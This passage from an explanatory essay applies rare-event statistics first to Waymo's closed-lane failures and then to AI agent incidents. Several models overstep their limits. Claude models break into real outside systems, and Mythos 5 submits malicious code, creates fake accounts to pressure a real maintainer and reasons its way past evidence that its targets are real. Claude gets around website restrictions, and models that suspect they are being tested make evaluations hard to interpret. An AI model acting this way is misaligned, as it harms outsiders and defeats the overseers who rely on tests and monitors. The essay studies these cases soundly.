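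The average is therefore almost no guide to how the cars handle closed lanes, just as the overall rate of bad answers was little guide to Claude's misrouted requests. The closed-lane incidents don't cast doubt on the average either, because a car can be much safer than a person on ordinary roads and still be worse at reading traffic cones. Finding out whether it is worse would require comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers per closure encountered. School buses need the same kind of comparison, because human drivers also pass them illegally. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do so before it decided on the 2025 recall, but the filing doesn't give the figures.

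Software errors also cluster differently from human ones. If a person misreads a row of cones, the drivers behind may well read it correctly. On May 18, seven Waymo cars went wrong. An average over hundreds of millions of miles doesn't show how many cars could make the same mistake in one night, when people may be working on foot in the closed lane.

### Two readings of the same record

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said its cars enter closed lanes only in unusual circumstances. On its reading, the core assumption is that its cars drive more safely than people do, and a mistaken prediction about a bus or a failure to recognize a construction zone is a fault in an auxiliary part, which engineers can repair. The crash record strongly supports the core assumption, and nothing that happened in November refutes it.

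The DMV was concerned with a narrower assumption, that the cars can recognize and obey temporary changes to the road. Driverless freeway service depends on that, because every freeway has closures and police stops. The record supports the DMV on this point, since two rounds of repairs had failed within seven months, and the second had addressed this same class of error.

The software may also have a deeper fault. Waymo wrote in the school-bus filing that the software had prioritized keeping out of a bus's way over staying still, and in the June filing that it had sometimes prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards over avoiding a construction zone. In both cases, it ranked two reasonable goals in the wrong order in a scene its engineers had not planned for. If this is a general weakness, patches for individual scenes will keep working on those scenes and failing on new ones. But two examples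 are weak evidence, since almost any driving mistake looks like a wrong priority in retrospect.

Waymo can test whether its next patch works on unfamiliar closures, because it still drives on freeways with trained specialists in the cars. It could withhold some kinds of closure from the engineers who write the patch, such as an unusual arrangement of cones or a ramp with a missing sign, and then test the finished software on them. If the software does as well on those as on the familiar ones, the patch is good in Lakatos's sense. The DMV wants proof that the system responds reliably before lifting the restriction, and that could take a long time. Waymo's cars would have to encounter about 3,000 varied closures without entering any to show with 95 percent confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000.

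A control chart of all injury crashes would probably have shown nothing unusual in any of these months. A separate count of closed-lane entries would have raised an alarm in April, when five cars made the same error in one day, and Waymo did respond then. After the June patch, Waymo also needed a limit on recurrences. If it had decided in advance to end driverless freeway trips after three more entries, it would have stopped them by November 5, before the three incidents of November 9 and the DMV's order.

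## Misconduct by AI agents: rare events or a wrong picture of the model

Developers train AI agents to pursue intended aims and respect limits, then let them carry out long tasks, such as writing software or using websites, with little supervision. In rare cases, an agent harms people who have nothing to do with its task. A few such acts among millions of runs could be stray errors by a sound model, or they could mean that training did not give the model the aims its developers assume it has.

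### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model does something harmful with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no incident in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 percent when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln 0.05\approx-3$. A developer who sees no incident in 10,000 runs can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The 3,000 closures that Waymo's cars would have to pass come from the same rule. After one incident, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

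The rule assumes that every incident is detected. If monitoring catches a harmful run with probability $d$, the bound becomes $3/(dn)$, so a monitor that misses two out of three incidents triples the bound.

The bound also applies only to situations like those in the sample. Suppose an agent does something harmful only when it has internet access and a task it can't finish by permitted means. This situation arises in one run in a million, and the agent then causes harm 80 percent of the time. A developer who checks 100,000 randomly chosen runs has a 92 percent chance of finding no harm, and would then be right to conclude that the overall rate is below 3 in 100,000. But if the developer deliberately created the rare situation, two runs would have a 96 percent chance of exposing the problem.

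In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Runs counted | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| About 141,000 cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
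| Simulated test resembling one incident, Claude Mythos 5 only | not given | about 80% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because they cover different mixtures of models and the last one counts severely harmful actions in a simulation. Four of the seven runs were attempts at the same test and hit the same target, so they are closer to one event than four. But these details can't explain why the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 50 million. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no occasion to take such actions.

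Seven is also a minimum, because Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents. When the company tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed the most serious incident because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that nothing in the environment was real.

### The UK AISI incident, July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, had a similar incident that summer. It was testing models on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which they must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off to see what the models could do.

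On July 28, a security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Claude Mythos 5 and one to all the other models combined. Claude Mythos 5 had 43 runs, so its observed rate was 21 percent, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 36 percent.

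In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer rejected the code and that the institute found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. A possible innocent explanation was that the model had mistaken real people for simulated ones.

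### Replaying the scenario

One run can't show whether the model would have stopped if it had known better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AISI report, therefore replayed it many times with different information:

1. They took the record of the run up to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the code and condensed it into a summary, as agent software routinely does during long tasks.
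2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, which indicated or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model carry on from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A second model invented the responses of the outside world, so nothing reached the real internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether the attack would harm a real person.

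The experiment used 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. Mythos 5 continued the attack at the same rate at every level. With all 16 clarifications it continued in all 25 replays, so by the reasoning behind the $3/n$ rule, the true rate in that situation is at least about 89 percent. Yet with only about four clarifications, it already answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the task.

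This is a severe test of the innocent explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked only because it took the maintainer for a simulation. If that were true, it should have attacked less often as evidence grew that the maintainer was real, but its attack rate did not fall.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether the model attacked only because it had no instruction against it. When they added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays, down from all 25. Information about the victim, by contrast, had made no difference. The prohibition might have worked even better in the user's own instructions, where such limits usually appear. Still, 12 percent is a high rate of disobeying an explicit order not to harm someone.

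Anthropic got a somewhat different result when it replayed its own Mythos 5 incident. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's conduct, but unambiguous evidence did make it stop. Anthropic's scenario differed from UK AISI's, and UK AISI's clarifications may not have been strong enough evidence to make a model stop.

Replays can also show that a good outcome was luck. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped the attack. When the company reran the scenario from earlier points, the model continued the attack on most attempts. Someone reading only the original record would have taken the stop as evidence of good judgment.

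### Bad arguments for a convenient conclusion

When UK AISI asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often answered no and gave reasons that did not support the answer. In 90 percent of its responses, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project. Human programmers who use such assistants commonly have such a file, so it is about equally likely to be there whether the maintainer is real or simulated, and it should hardly change the odds. In 12 percent of responses, the model treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although it was 2026.

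Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They point out that Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. They also point out that every invalid reason favored carrying on. This second observation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer really was a person, and arguments for a false conclusion are more likely to be bad. A fairer test would include a simulated maintainer, to see whether the model then argues equally badly that the maintainer is a person.

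Anthropic ran a better control on its own incident by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the task. These copies were much more likely to interpret the evidence as signs of a real system than the model had been during the attack. Since the model and the evidence were the same, the difference must have come from the original context, which included a task to finish.

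### One hundred other scenarios

A replay that begins with an attack already half prepared can measure how often a model continues the attack, but not how often it would start one. UK AISI tests these separately when it studies whether models sabotage safety research. One test checks for unprompted sabotage, and another starts partway through an attempt.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also ran 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, and the researchers recorded whether the model then attacked someone outside the challenge.

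| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
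| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero counts for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical difficulties. When the same researchers replayed the July attack and had GPT-5.5 take over after Mythos 5 had done much of the work, it frequently continued the attack. Its 500 clean runs are therefore weak evidence of what it does when an attack is easy. Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays either.

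Even for Opus 5.5, the bound is looser than 1 percent (3/300), because the 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If a model behaves the same way on every attempt at a scenario, there are only 100 independent results and the bound is 3 percent.

Changing the scenarios can affect the measured rate more than any such correction. In Anthropic's simulated test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent or less here.

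### When the model suspects a test

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 behaved much better, but their reasoning also mentioned a possible test of their conduct much more often. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in only 2 percent of runs. UK AISI therefore could not tell whether the newer models had better aims or were better at recognizing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as the main disagreement between the institute and Anthropic, which attributes more of the improvement to training.

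Anthropic has some evidence for its view. In its September assessment, newer models did best on a separate test of biased reasoning, and adding more alignment exercises to training reduced bias on that test. Training therefore probably had an effect, but these results don't show how much of the fall from 60 percent to nearly zero was due to training.

Suppose a model commits no harmful act in 300 runs but suspects a test in 240 of them. Only the other 60 show how it acts when it doesn't suspect one. For those runs, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of 5 percent on the rate of harmful acts, instead of the 1 percent calculated from all 300. Even 5 percent may be too low, because a model doesn't always write down its suspicions.

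A test can also make a model look worse than it is if the model suspects that the situation isn't real. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might be more careful with real people. In Anthropic's simulated test, the newer Claude models also took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

Mythos 5 has wrongly said that real people weren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues also report that OpenAI found its model describing its situation as a simulation in 0.76 percent of internal deployment traffic. They recommend treating harmful conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. That seems right, because a developer can't rely on an excuse that the model also gives when the excuse is false.

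To find out whether a newer model behaves better because of its training or because it suspects it is being tested, researchers could make the same scenarios more realistic in stages. If the model's harmful conduct rises as its suspicion falls, much of the improvement was an effect of being tested. If the rate stays low, the case that training made the difference becomes much stronger.

### Smaller infractions on real websites

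All of these attacks happened in cybersecurity exercises, where testers had asked the model to break into something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers a wider range of work. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

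Anthropic found that in most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. The company judged these cases far less serious than the break-ins and found minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

The pattern in these cases matters more than the damage they caused. If they were unrelated mistakes, we would expect some to involve Claude giving up too early or asking permission too often, though Anthropic was looking for harmful actions and might not have recorded those mistakes. As with Waymo's cars and school buses, calculating a rate would also require counting the times Claude met a restriction and respected it.

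### Stray errors, a bad test or a disposition

Chance error is the least plausible explanation, because it should seldom recur when the same situation is replayed, and this behavior recurred every time.

The test set-up contributed. Cyber Daily reports that the institute admitted it had misconfigured the tasks, leaving them with no apparent solution and pushing the models toward more transgressive methods. The institute also had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training. An explicit prohibition had a sharp effect, which supports this account. The incident also could not have happened on a network cut off from the internet.

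But a wrong prediction can rest on more than one false assumption, and a faulty test doesn't rule out a problem with the model. Opus 5.5 received the same summaries in the replays but did not attack. Anthropic first described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, but withdrew that description in September because the models had discounted strong evidence that their targets were real.

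The remaining explanation is a disposition in the model. The evidence suggests that Mythos 5 tends to keep going when only a forbidden route is left, and to argue away the objection to taking it. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence in the four incidents it investigated. It considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for a cyberattack and other safeguards are active. The October cases, though much milder, give some reason to doubt that the tendency is limited to cybersecurity.

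The problem also extends beyond one company. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's model attacked outsiders more often than its predecessors had.

The cause in training is uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewards reasoning that lets a model finish its task, whether or not it is true, much as user ratings may have taught GPT-4o to flatter. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training records, but this reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of that idea.

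Mythos 5 could usually recognize harm when asked. The assumption that failed was that a model that can recognize harm will also avoid it in the middle of a long, difficult task.

### Low risk for the wrong reason

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low. On October 20, the independent evaluator METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR (2026) had already reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

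METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

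Anthropic and METR agree on the rating but not on how strongly the evidence supports it. This disagreement will matter more as models improve. If an agent attempts serious harm in one run in a million and succeeds in 1 percent of attempts, 100 million runs produce an average of 100 attempts and one success. If a more capable model makes as many attempts but succeeds half the time, the average rises to 50 successes. More capable models may also make more attempts, since when Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not attack, it was mainly because of practical obstacles.

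A control chart of harmful acts across all of Anthropic's transcripts would have shown almost nothing. Stratified testing would have found the problem quickly if someone had included tasks with no permitted solution. At Mythos 5's 60 percent rate, the gambler who always bets 2 against a tolerance of 5 percent would typically have raised the alarm after about five runs. Anthropic says it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about what was real. It has now added one. By Lakatos's standard, the next model should also have to pass on kinds of obstacle that were in neither its training nor those tests.
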